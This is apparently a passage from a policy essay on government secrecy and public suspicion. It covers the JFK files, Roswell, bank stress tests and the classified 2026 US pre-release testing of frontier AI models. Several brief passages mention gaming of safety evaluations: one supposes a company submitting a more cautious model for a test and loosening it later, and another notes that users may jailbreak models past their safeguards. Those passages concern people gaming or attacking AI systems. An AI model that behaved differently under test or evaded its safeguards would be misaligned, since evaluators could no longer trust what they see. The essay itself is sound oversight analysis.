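Psychologists have begun to measure conspiracy beliefs about AI, but they mostly ask about surveillance and control. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) asked 300 people how much they agreed with ten statements, half about people misusing AI and half about AI turning against humanity. The average response was 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly on the side of disagreement.

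Conspiracy beliefs had no correlation with how transparent people thought AI was. "Transparent" here meant that ordinary people could understand an AI system's decisions, so the result does not rule out secrecy as a cause. A person can find a chatbot's answers easy to follow and still suspect its maker of hiding a failed safety test.

People believed more in conspiracies when they thought AI could act without human help or had interests that conflicted with those of its users. Later experiments by the same team varied both features in descriptions of AI for shopping or banking and produced similar results, mostly because AI with these features seemed more threatening to society. Publishing a candid safety test report that a model had acted on its own against its instructions might therefore increase conspiracy beliefs by frightening people, even if it also made the tester seem more honest.

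Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, developed a 30-item questionnaire with 788 Turkish volunteers, whose average age was 25. Its five themes are global control, disinformation, human labour and intelligence, the arms race, and personal relationships; concealment of test results is not among them. One statement they drafted was that AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans. Someone could agree with this prediction without believing that anyone had kept a secret, so a high score on such a questionnaire may partly reflect fear of AI.

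### Questions nobody seems to have asked

No published poll appears to have asked people whether AI companies or the government are hiding dangerous test results. The closest question is Quinnipiac's, which asks whether businesses are doing enough to be "transparent about their use of AI". In March 2026, 76 per cent said they weren't, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. But the question covers any business that uses AI, so a respondent could have been thinking of a bank that passes its chatbot off as human, rather than of safety tests.

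Pollsters also don't seem to have asked how many Americans know that their government tests AI models, or that it may classify the results. People can't distrust the government over a secret test they have never heard of. More than half of Verasight's respondents weren't familiar enough with the dispute over Anthropic's model to choose a side, so awareness of the tests may be low too.

People are poor at predicting their own reactions, so asking them what would make them trust AI companies more can mislead. In Prajod and colleagues' small experiment, most participants preferred the detailed notice about AI, but those who had read such notices were less likely to want to subscribe. The same problem could affect Just Capital's finding that 51 per cent of respondents thought a pause in AI development would increase their trust in the companies.

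Surveys would be more useful if they asked how often people think officials withhold test results. A pollster could ask, "Out of 100 AI tests that found a serious danger, how many do you think the government would keep secret?" and then repeat the question for tests that found no serious danger. Comparing the two answers would show how much a withheld result should add to a respondent's suspicion.

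## Historical cases of government secrecy and partial disclosure

Historical cases show what people came to believe during decades of secrecy, and whether they changed their minds when the records opened. Experiments on secrecy usually last less than an hour, whereas the United States government kept some records of President Kennedy's assassination secret for more than sixty years. Historical cases have no control group, however, because nobody can observe what people would have believed if the CIA had published its Kennedy files in 1964.

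Three of the five cases here involve secrets about things people badly wanted explained: the assassination, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and strange objects in the sky. In the other two, tests of banks and decisions about software flaws, officials publish a good deal but keep one part secret.

### The Kennedy assassination

The Warren Commission, a federal inquiry, concluded in 1964 that Lee Harvey Oswald had shot President John F. Kennedy in Dallas on 22 November 1963, and found no conspiracy. Jack Ruby, a nightclub owner, had killed Oswald two days after the shooting, so no court tested the evidence. The intelligence agencies kept their records secret, and even the official inquiries sealed theirs. The Assassination Records Review Board (1998), which later opened many of the files, blamed Cold War fears for much of this secrecy. It thought that thirty years of secrecy had led Americans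 to believe the government had something to hide.

The polls only partly fit that explanation. According to Gallup's *Decades Later, Most Americans Doubt Lone Gunman Killed JFK*, 52 per cent of Americans suspected a conspiracy within days of the shooting, before the government had time to hide much.

| Year | Thought others were involved | State of the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 52% | Inquiry not yet begun |
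| 1966 | 50% | Mostly closed |
| 1976 | 81% | Mostly closed |
| 1983 | 74% | Mostly closed |
| 1993 | 75% | Disclosure law passed the year before |
| 2001 | 81% | More than 4 million pages open |
| 2013 | 61% | Some documents still withheld |
| 2023 | 65% | About 99% open |

The largest rise in public suspicion about the Kennedy assassination came between 1966 and 1976, though the files were about as closed in 1976 as in 1966. During that decade, the Watergate scandal broke, and the Senate's Church Committee found that the CIA and FBI had withheld information from the Warren Commission. Evidence of past concealment may have raised suspicion more than the concealment itself did.

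Opening the files didn't quickly lower suspicion either. The review board had finished its work by 2001, but Carlson's *Most Americans Believe Oswald Conspired With Others to Kill JFK* reported that belief in a conspiracy that year, at 81 per cent, matched the previous high. Belief fell by 20 points over the next twelve years. That could be a delayed effect of the releases, as books based on them reached the public. Generational change is a less likely cause, since younger adults were more likely than older ones to suspect a conspiracy in 2003.

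Polls by different companies are hard to compare. In July 2023, Rasmussen Reports (2023) found that 38 per cent of likely voters believed in a conspiracy, 27 points below Gallup's figure that October. Almost a quarter of Rasmussen's respondents were undecided, compared with about 6 per cent of Gallup's, so some of the gap may reflect how easy each poll made it to give no opinion.

### A board with the power to open files

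Oliver Stone's 1991 film *JFK*, which dramatised several conspiracy theories, helped persuade Congress to pass a law in 1992 that ordered agencies to collect their records on the Kennedy assassination and created a review board to decide which ones could stay secret. The board's five members were private citizens with training in history, archives or law. They had security clearances and could order an agency to declassify a document, and only the president could overrule them.

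The law on Kennedy assassination records presumed that every record should be open unless the agency gave "clear and convincing evidence" of harm. The Assassination Records Review Board's *Review Board Recommendations* explains that general appeals to national security or privacy didn't meet this standard, because the board wanted to know exactly what harm would follow. When the board withheld a detail, such as an agent's name, it preferred to substitute wording that showed what kind of detail was missing. Agencies also had to describe their searches in signed declarations, under penalty of perjury.

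The board voted on more than 27,000 documents. As agencies learned how it would rule, they agreed to release over 33,000 more without a vote. But the board started work 18 months late, and its fixed closing date in 1998 let uncooperative agencies try to outlast it.

Judging by the 2001 poll, the board failed to restore public confidence as Congress had hoped. But its task was to release records so that people could draw their own conclusions, and it drew none itself. Someone who read the files and still suspected a conspiracy would have better, or at least more specific, reasons than before, which no pollster measured.

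The 1992 law required agencies to release the remaining records by October 2017, unless the president judged that the harm would outweigh the public interest. President Trump postponed some releases, and President Biden postponed them again. *Populist Transparency* (Brandon, 2025), an archivist's history of the law, reports that 4,684 documents were still withheld in whole or in part in June 2023. The early batches changed few minds. *Americans continue to doubt JFK assassination was work of one man* (Frankovic, 2017) reports that fewer than one in five Americans thought Oswald had acted alone, while two in three approved of the releases.

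In January 2025 Trump ordered the release of all remaining files on John F. Kennedy's assassination. The order also covered the killings of Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 70 per cent of voters favoured the order and 57 per cent thought the files were likely to contain significant new information. Starting on 18 March, the National Archives (2025) released over 80,000 pages within 24 hours.

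Officials seem to have hidden harmless material very often in the last Kennedy assassination files, as most of the newly visible passages turned out to be dull. WPXI's *63K once-classified pages from JFK assassination released* (2025) reports that, according to the author Philip Shenon, researchers had already seen virtually all the documents with redactions. Fortune (2025) quoted Jefferson Morley, a leading researcher on the assassination, who was pleased that much of the "rampant overclassification of trivial information" was gone but said that two-thirds of the promised files were missing.

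Brandon argues that the 2025 release encouraged conspiracy thinking anyway, because the disclosure seemed to prove that there had always been something to hide. This is plausible, but Brandon offers no survey taken before and after the release. The high expectations beforehand may be a bigger problem, because a person who expects a revelation and gets an informant's name may decide that the real secret is still being withheld.

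### Withholding and lying

Some of the suspicion about the Kennedy files was correct. In November 2026 a House task force published a report on what the released records and its own investigation revealed. According to *Read the new JFK assassination report in full* (Mollman, 2026), the task force found that the CIA had collected at least 180 pages on Oswald in the four years before the assassination, and that more than 20 CIA staff had written or signed reports about him.

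The task force found that three senior CIA officers had given investigators false or misleading accounts:

- Richard Helms told the Warren Commission in 1964 that the agency's information on Oswald was "probably minimal".
- James Angleton denied under oath that Oswald had been the subject of a CIA project, although Angleton oversaw a programme that intercepted Oswald's letters.
- George Joannides had overseen a CIA-backed group of Cuban exiles that publicised Oswald's support for Fidel Castro. He later became the CIA's contact for a congressional inquiry into the assassination and didn't reveal this.

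Axios' *Secret CIA report boasted about tricking Congress in JFK probe, whistleblower says* (2025) describes a more serious allegation, that the CIA congratulated itself in writing for deceiving Congress. The allegation rests on a whistleblower's account. The task force's findings don't establish that the CIA took part in Kennedy's assassination or knew of a plot.

People could be right that the CIA was covering something up and wrong about what it was. The agency had watched Oswald for four years and failed to stop him, so it had an obvious motive to play down its interest in him. Gallup's question about who killed Kennedy doesn't distinguish the belief that the CIA was hiding something from beliefs about what it was hiding. Gallup did find that the share of conspiracy believers who blamed some part of the government rose from 25 per cent in 2013 to 38 per cent in 2023, or from about 15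 to 25 per cent of all adults.

Lying about a file, unlike withholding it, gives people a false answer and later a reason to doubt the next one. If Helms had refused to describe the file in public, the Warren Commission could still have asked to read it in private. By telling the commission that there was little to read, he made it less likely to ask.

The delay also made the disclosure less useful. Investigators could have questioned all three officers about Oswald's file in 1964, but the officers died long before the 2025 release, so nobody can now answer the questions the documents raise.

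Late releases can also produce new rumours. The task force authenticated a letter in which Ruby claimed that Vice President Lyndon Johnson had known of the assassination in advance, but it didn't establish whether the claim was true. The release is also incomplete. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets Releases Report*, nobody can yet certify that the public has received every record the 1992 law covers. The missing material, which is likely to feed suspicion, includes six items that someone removed from the CIA's file on Gordon McLendon, the radio station owner whose family supplied the Ruby letter.

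### The 28 pages

In December 2002 two congressional committees completed a joint inquiry into intelligence failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. When Congress published the report in 2003, it left out 28 pages on possible foreign support for the hijackers, because the Bush administration had refused to declassify them. People often attribute these pages to the 9/11 Commission, a separate body that reported in 2004.

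The administration said that publishing the pages would reveal intelligence sources and methods. Many people thought it was protecting Saudi Arabia, although the Saudi foreign minister publicly asked for the pages' release in 2003. *New Monkey Cage*, a blog post by Nyhan, Dudding and a third researcher from the Flight 800 experiments, describes how the secrecy fuelled claims that the government was covering up Saudi complicity.

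Congress released the pages in July 2016, with some redactions. They described contacts between hijackers and people who might have had links to the Saudi government, but many of these were leads that investigators hadn't verified. By then, the 9/11 Commission had found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution, or senior Saudi officials, had funded al-Qaeda. Citizens could read this later conclusion, but they couldn't read the earlier suspicions for 13 years, which made the conclusion look like part of a cover-up.

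This was an acknowledged secret, since the public knew the subject and even the number of pages. Pozen suggests that people react less angrily to such secrets than to unacknowledged ones, but acknowledgement didn't prevent a controversy here. It may have given campaigners a clear demand, because senators and victims' families could ask for 28 specific pages rather than for whatever the government might have.

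Nobody seems to have asked Americans the same polling question about Saudi involvement in the September 11 attacks before and after the 28 pages were released, so the release's effect on belief is unknown. The closest figure is from YouGov, which found that 20 per cent think the US government was behind the attacks, but that is a different theory, and the 28 pages contained nothing that could test it. Nyhan and colleagues use their experiments on redactions to explain the controversy. The experiments make this explanation plausible but can't show that it is right in this case.

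### Secret aircraft and flying saucers

In July 1947 an army airfield at Roswell, New Mexico, announced it had recovered a "flying disc" from a ranch. Within a day the military said the object was a weather balloon. The Air Force concluded in 1994 that the debris had probably come from Project Mogul, a secret programme that sent microphones up on balloons to listen for Soviet nuclear tests.

Most people had forgotten about Roswell by the late 1970s, when an officer who had handled the debris said it hadn't come from Earth. Writers then treated the weather balloon story as evidence of a cover-up. They were right that it was false, though it had caused no harm in the previous thirty years.

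The government told more false stories about aircraft. In 1955 the CIA began testing the U-2, a spy plane that flew above 60,000 feet, at least three times as high as most airliners of the time. Airline pilots saw it glinting in the sun and reported strange objects. Gerald Haines, a government historian, described in a 1997 article how Air Force investigators matched such reports to secret flights, then told the public that the sightings had causes such as ice crystals. Officials who had worked on the spy planes estimated that these flights caused more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. That estimate comes from their later recollections, so the real share may be quite different.

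In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that in the 1980s an Air Force colonel had given faked photographs of flying saucers to a bar owner near Area 51, the secret test site in Nevada, to draw attention away from a new stealth fighter. A Pentagon office had learned of this while reviewing the history of UFO claims, but left it out of its 2024 public report.

These lies had an advantage over silence. If the Air Force had refused to explain only the sightings caused by secret planes, Soviet analysts could have mapped the refusals to work out where the planes flew. The Air Force could have avoided this by refusing to comment on any sighting, but then it couldn't have calmed people about the many that were really planets or clouds. An agency that tests AI models faces the same choice if it sometimes denies having tested a model. It could protect the secret without lying by refusing to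 discuss any unreleased model.

Official disclosures about UFOs barely reduced public suspicion. In Gallup polls, 71 per cent of Americans thought in 1996 that the government knew more about UFOs than it was telling, and 68 per cent thought so in 2019. Between the two polls, the Air Force published a second Roswell report, the CIA described how U-2 flights had been reported as UFOs, and in 2013 the CIA acknowledged Area 51. The Roswell report didn't help much. It attributed memories of alien bodies to crash-test dummies, most of which the Air Force had dropped in the 1950s, years after the incident.

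The polls may also have measured the wrong belief again. The government did know more than it was telling, so many of the 71 per cent were right. Someone could read every declassified page about the U-2, stop believing in aliens, and still answer yes.

### Selective declassification

Officials can also mislead people with genuine documents by releasing the ones that suit them and keeping the rest classified. Dudding calls this selective declassification when an authorised official declassifies a limited set of material for a self-serving political goal, shares it with a chosen audience, often the press, and intentionally gives a misleading impression of the subject.

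The Iraq estimate of 2002 is Dudding's main example. The Bush administration used the same method again in 2003, after a former diplomat attacked its claims in the *New York Times*. It declassified the estimate's eight-page "Key Judgments", which helped to answer him, but not the full document. President Obama released some of the papers that American forces had seized in the raid on Osama bin Laden, and the selection supported the White House's account that he was still an important leader. President Trump ordered the partial declassification of a surveillance warrant on Carter Page, a former campaign adviser, to discredit the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election.

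Leakers usually have to stay anonymous, but a president can present a declassified document publicly and take credit for transparency. Journalists can confirm that the document is real, which makes it more persuasive even if it isn't representative of the full record.

Dudding's evidence that the method works is weaker. Congress voted for war, and most Republicans came to see the Russia investigation as a witch hunt, but in both cases the method was only one part of a much larger campaign, and party loyalty alone could have produced the second result. The definition is also hard to apply at the time, because it depends on intent and on documents that outsiders can't read. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether an official released only three pages of a report because the rest were unsafe to publish or because the rest were unflattering.

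Dudding contrasts selective declassification with releases meant purely for transparency, such as the release of the Kennedy records. Brandon's account of the 2025 order complicates that contrast, since a president can open files for political gain. Still, the order covered the whole collection, and a politician who orders the release of everything has much less control over what people will learn, even if the goal may be self-serving.

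### Bank stress tests

Regulators can guard against the temptation to publish selectively by committing to publish before they know the results. American bank regulators have had to do this since the financial crisis.

In early 2009, investors didn't know which large American banks could survive a deeper recession. The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated the losses of the 19 largest under a hypothetical economic scenario, and in May they published the results for each bank. Ten of the banks needed a total of about $75 billion in additional capital. A 2010 law required annual tests and a public summary of the results. The Fed now publishes the scenario in advance, including figures such as the unemployment rate and the fall in house prices.

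For most of the bank stress-testing programme's history, the regulator kept secret the detailed models it used to estimate a bank's losses in a given scenario. If bankers knew that a model underestimated the risk of a certain kind of loan, they could make more of those loans and pass the test without becoming safer. AI testers keep their questions secret for much the same reason.

Polls on whether the public suspects a cover-up in bank stress tests are hard to find, but share prices show whether investors learned anything from the results. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, found that investors had largely guessed which banks would fall short in 2009, but not by how much. Banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls lost value compared with the others. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) studied later tests and found unusually large price movements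 and heavy trading in the tested banks' shares when the results came out. Investors raised their opinion of some banks and lowered it of others, as they should when disclosure is useful.

Bank stress test results became easier to predict over time. Glasserman and Tangirala (2016) found that a bank's projected losses in one year closely matched those of the year before. Investors therefore learn less from each new test, and bankers can guess a good deal about the hidden models used to run it.

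Banks also found a way to look better that required knowing the date of the test but not the models. Cornett, Minnick and colleagues (2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter the test used as its starting point, then let them fall again. An AI company that knows when a government test will take place could similarly submit a more cautious version of its model and make it less cautious later.

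Secrecy also has a drawback. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) use a mathematical model to compare the risks of revealing and hiding a regulator's stress test. Banks game the test if it is revealed, but if it is hidden, they may avoid worthwhile loans that they fear the regulator will mark down. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier, and in some circumstances it should still reveal part of its model. Trade groups for American banks made a similar complaint about secrecy when they sued the Fed in December 2024. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its models and invite comments on them.

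The Federal Reserve publishes the scenarios it uses in bank stress tests, so outsiders can see what the tests leave out. In its most severe scenario for 2022, interest rates stayed near zero. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the tests, but the published scenarios showed that recent tests had done little to cover the risk of rising rates.

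People keep trusting published results only if the test is hard enough. In July 2010, European regulators passed 84 of 91 banks in stress tests, including Ireland's two largest. Four months later Ireland needed an international bailout, largely because of its banks, and investors treated the next round of European results with more suspicion.

Citizens may respond less well to the same arrangement than investors, who have money at stake and employ analysts to read the results.

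### Decisions about software flaws

When an American intelligence agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer, which will fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign computers. Criminals or another country may find the same flaw in the meantime. Officials from several agencies weigh these interests in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

The US government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws was secret at first. In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protected much of the world's internet traffic, and Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about it for at least two years. The government denied this the same day. Later that month, a White House official publicly described the process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued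 for the written policy and received a redacted copy in 2015.

The suspicion became more concrete in 2017, when hackers published an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. That May, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers worldwide. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for about five years before warning Microsoft.

That November the White House published a charter for the process. It lists the participating agencies and the questions they must consider, and it commits the government to annual reports with at least an unclassified summary. Decisions about particular flaws remain classified because announcing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The charter also allows exceptions, such as flaws the government learns about under agreements with partners who restrict disclosure.

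Outsiders can therefore criticise the rules but can't see how officials apply them. For example, they may notice that the Commerce Department has a seat and consumer groups don't, but they can't tell whether the department's representatives ever win an argument with the NSA.

The few published statistics don't settle the question. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but didn't say whether it had used them first. In February 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported that the government had finally released an unclassified figure for one year, 2023, when it disclosed 39 flaws, including ten it had considered in earlier years and kept secret. The government didn't publish the number it was still keeping secret, so the share it disclosed can't be calculated. The 39 flaws would be about nine-tenths of the total if it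 was keeping 4, but less than a tenth if it was keeping 400.

Officials could publish that total without identifying any flaw, though they might worry that foreign governments would learn from it how large the agencies' stockpiles were. A yearly count of AI tests, divided into alarming and reassuring results, would reveal even less if it covered many models.

There seems to be no polling on whether the charter changed anyone's opinion. Most Americans have probably never heard of the process, so any effect would have been on security researchers, software companies and journalists. The charter did allow them to ask better questions. Before 2014 they could only ask whether the government had a policy, but Zetter could later ask why the promised reports were missing.

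### Secrets that nobody suspected

The Kennedy files, the 28 pages and Roswell are famous because people suspected a cover-up. A historian who collects famous cases will find suspicion in nearly all of them, even if most secrets never arouse any.

Suppose a government keeps 1,000 secret programmes and people develop conspiracy theories about 20 of them. The true rate is 2 per cent, but a book about only the 20 best-known cases would make it look like 100 per cent. Connelly (2018), in *State Secrecy, Archival Negligence, and the End of History*, notes that the National Archives already held almost 100,000 cubic feet of classified records in 1961. Hardly any of those records can have inspired a conspiracy theory.

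The same problem affects any conclusion about lying. People know about the false U-2 stories because the CIA later admitted them. Other cover stories may never have been exposed, so nobody can count them. Officials who remember them may think lying is safer than the public record suggests.

Conspiracy theories also form around events that involved little secrecy. NASA broadcast the 1969 moon landing live, yet 18 per cent of Americans told YouGov that it was probably or definitely staged. In the same survey, 54 per cent thought that Oswald hadn't acted alone in killing Kennedy. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, but so may Oswald's own murder and the fact that a second gunman would require a much smaller conspiracy than a faked moon landing.

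Stress tests and the software process, the two cases in which officials publish some information and keep the rest secret, have the opposite bias. Scholars study them partly because they seem to work as models, and a regulator whose partial disclosures everyone ignored would not have been included here.

A fairer study would start with a random sample of declassified programmes rather than with public suspicions. Researchers could search newspapers from the time for signs that anyone had suspected the programmes. They could also compare programmes that officials had acknowledged, refused to discuss or lied about, and check whether suspicion grew after the government released the records. The sample would still omit programmes whose records remain classified or have been destroyed.

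## The United States government's unpublished AI tests in 2026

In 2026 American officials announced AI tests, reportedly stopped publishing reports, forced two commercial models offline for 18 days and finished a set of rules that they refused to release. Journalists and lawyers recorded the reasons officials gave at the time, whereas historians often have to wait decades to learn why a government kept something secret. Most of the test results are still secret.

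### More tests, fewer reports

On 5 May, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. NIST explained that the models companies supply often have reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from several agencies comment on the work through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it gave no results and didn't indicate how many had led to a public report.

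Four weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed his executive order on AI security. He had pulled an earlier version amid worries that it would make the United States less competitive, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for a model's cyberattack abilities. A model above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

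Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. In the White House text, this period comes before the company gives the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days. News reports often describe the period instead as the 30 days before public release.

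The June order gave CAISI a smaller role than the May announcement had suggested. CAISI was the industry's main government contact for testing in May, but the order let the director of the NSA decide which models are covered. The list of officials the director must consult includes nobody from CAISI or the Commerce Department.

About a week after the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. The story relied on unnamed sources, but the reports did stop, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

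One possible innocent explanation is that officials who had just ordered a classified benchmark did not want another agency to publish similar scores. But the benchmark covers only cyberattack abilities, while the reported instruction covered capabilities in general. If the instruction also stopped reports on other subjects, such as biology, this explanation would not account for that.

A complete halt to publishing results at least prevents people from inferring how a model did from officials' silence about it. This works only if officials don't reveal their opinions of particular models in other ways, but they did so within days.

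### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit filed when it later sued for the government's AI records, officials had never before used this legal power to control access to an AI model.

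The directive barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone.

The administration publicly cited national security, fearing that hostile users would "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, but did not publish their names or the criteria for choosing them. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

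Someone who followed the news closely would therefore have known by July what officials had feared and that they were now satisfied. But officials don't appear to have published any test showing how easily users could jailbreak the models in early June, or how much harder that was by the end of the month. Lutnick's explanation was also ambiguous. AI researchers use "alignment" for a model's tendency to behave as its makers intend, but a reader could easily take the word to mean that Anthropic had agreed to cooperate.

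Anthropic promised to let federal testers examine its future frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale could make the next dispute easier to follow if Anthropic or the government publishes the scores.

In June, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) notes that officials issued no public order in that case. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were under similar restrictions for a while, but only Anthropic's customers lost models they were already using.

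### Finished and unpublished

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline, but wouldn't describe its contents or say when companies would start using it. Many people had expected to read the framework because the June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself. The official defended not publishing it by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

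The official was right that the government had no duty to publish the framework. Agencies have many unclassified papers that they never post online, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish this one. But the official didn't argue that publishing it would do harm. Myrick's participants objected most to secrecy that served no purpose, and when an official gives no security reason, people may assume that there isn't one.

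The next day, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep it private "baffling", according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that weren't invited might have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they hadn't seen. Nobody had announced whether foreign governments, including America's allies, could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

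Some of the contents leaked within hours. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covers only closed models, whose makers do not release the underlying files. A model must also be "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer employees may use it, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

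Officials at the meeting also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This is sensible because a company could otherwise game the review, as banks have gamed their stress tests.

Even the companies that attended the August meeting had trouble keeping track of the rules. They had commented on an earlier draft, but they couldn't scan or photograph the final version at the meeting, and a month later they were relying largely on memory. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, the final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release. One source joked that the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies they would know one when they made it.

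If these leaks are accurate, they include little that would help an attacker. The White House publishes its rules for software flaws and classifies only the individual decisions, but for AI models it has withheld both.

### The security case

Many of the arguments for secrecy are strong, though officials rarely made them in public. A benchmark for cyberattacks lists attacks worth attempting and provides a way to tell whether they worked. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that publishing the details could help malicious groups evaluate and improve their own systems. A hostile government could also train a model on the tasks until it passed.

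Publishing the threshold could also be risky. A company that knew the exact threshold could adjust its model to score just below it and avoid review. Foreign spies who knew the threshold and saw a model enter review would learn roughly how capable it was and whether it was worth stealing.

For a few weeks, the names of trusted partners may be among the most sensitive facts in the system, because they reveal who has a powerful hacking tool that nobody else can get. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the places that might receive such models, and few of them can defend themselves as well as an intelligence agency can. Suppose 100 organisations have early access and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into each one. An attacker who knows all 100 names and tries each has about a 63 per cent chance of breaking into at least one.

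Secrecy may also make companies more cooperative. The order rules out compulsory licensing, so the testers depend largely on companies' willingness to hand over unreleased models, often ones without safeguards. A company that expects an embarrassing public report may hand over a weaker model or none at all. Secret testing can therefore protect the public better than public testing, provided the problems it finds are fixed.

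However, this last argument also gives people a reason to worry about lenient testing. A tester who needs a company's goodwill to get its next model has a motive to be lenient with the current one, and if the results are secret, outsiders can't check whether that has happened.

The other arguments justify hiding attack tasks and thresholds, and perhaps partners' names until the model is widely available. They don't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the legal basis for the reviews. Campus Technology adds that hiding the entire process makes it hard for customers, smaller developers and researchers to judge whether officials apply the rules consistently.

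### Seven pages

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the text of the framework and related records, including those identifying the participating companies and the legal authority. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the White House had announced in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The group explicitly excluded the classified benchmark and threshold from its request.

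One agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, arguing that speed mattered because companies were releasing new models every few weeks or months, each under rules that outsiders could not examine in time. Its memorandum cited cases in which courts had ordered agencies to act quickly, including one about the Bush administration's legal justification for warrantless wiretapping.

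The first records, 132 pages from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had greyed out nearly all of the text. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, learned little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The redactions were far heavier than the fake ones Nyhan and colleagues tested.

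On 30 October the government refused to release any of the remaining records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. That agreement may have only set a schedule for producing records, which the group's lawyers had said shortly before that they expected to agree on. The government could meet such a schedule without releasing any records, as long as it responded on time.

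The refusal came with a list describing each withheld record, known as a Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it. There were 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the record the government says covers the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.
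- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early. They date from 25 June to 17 September.

The dates show that officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework, so any rules they followed in June can't have been the final ones.

| Item | Status | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
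| Cyberattack benchmark | Classified under the June order | That the order requires it |
| Threshold for covered models | Classified under the June order | That the NSA's director decides which models are covered |
| Framework | Described as unclassified in August, but withheld in October partly on national security grounds | Its title, date and length, and some leaked contents |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld on national security and commercial grounds | That they come from confidential customer lists |
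| Draft order of 24 May | Withheld as internal or legal advice, with no claim that it is classified | Its date, length and general subject |
| CAISI's unpublished results | Unknown | That the tests took place |

The framework's status is the strangest. The national security exemption the government cited applies to properly classified information. Yet in August the official had described the framework as unclassified, and dozens of people from private companies may have seen it the next day. Perhaps the official was mistaken, only part of the document is classified, or officials classified it later. The Obama administration's order on classification allows officials to classify a document after someone requests it, but only case by case and under a senior official's direction.

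The government's letter doesn't clear this up. In it, the government warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which falls between the "serious" and "exceptionally grave" damage used to define two official classification levels. It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the protection for internal deliberations. That protection fits a draft better than a finished set of rules, though it might cover parts of either. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

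The refusal itself revealed how long the framework was and how many approvals officials had sent, which no outsider knew before October. Campaigners can now ask for seven specific pages, as others once did for the 28 withheld pages of the September 11 inquiry.

### Who the testers answer to

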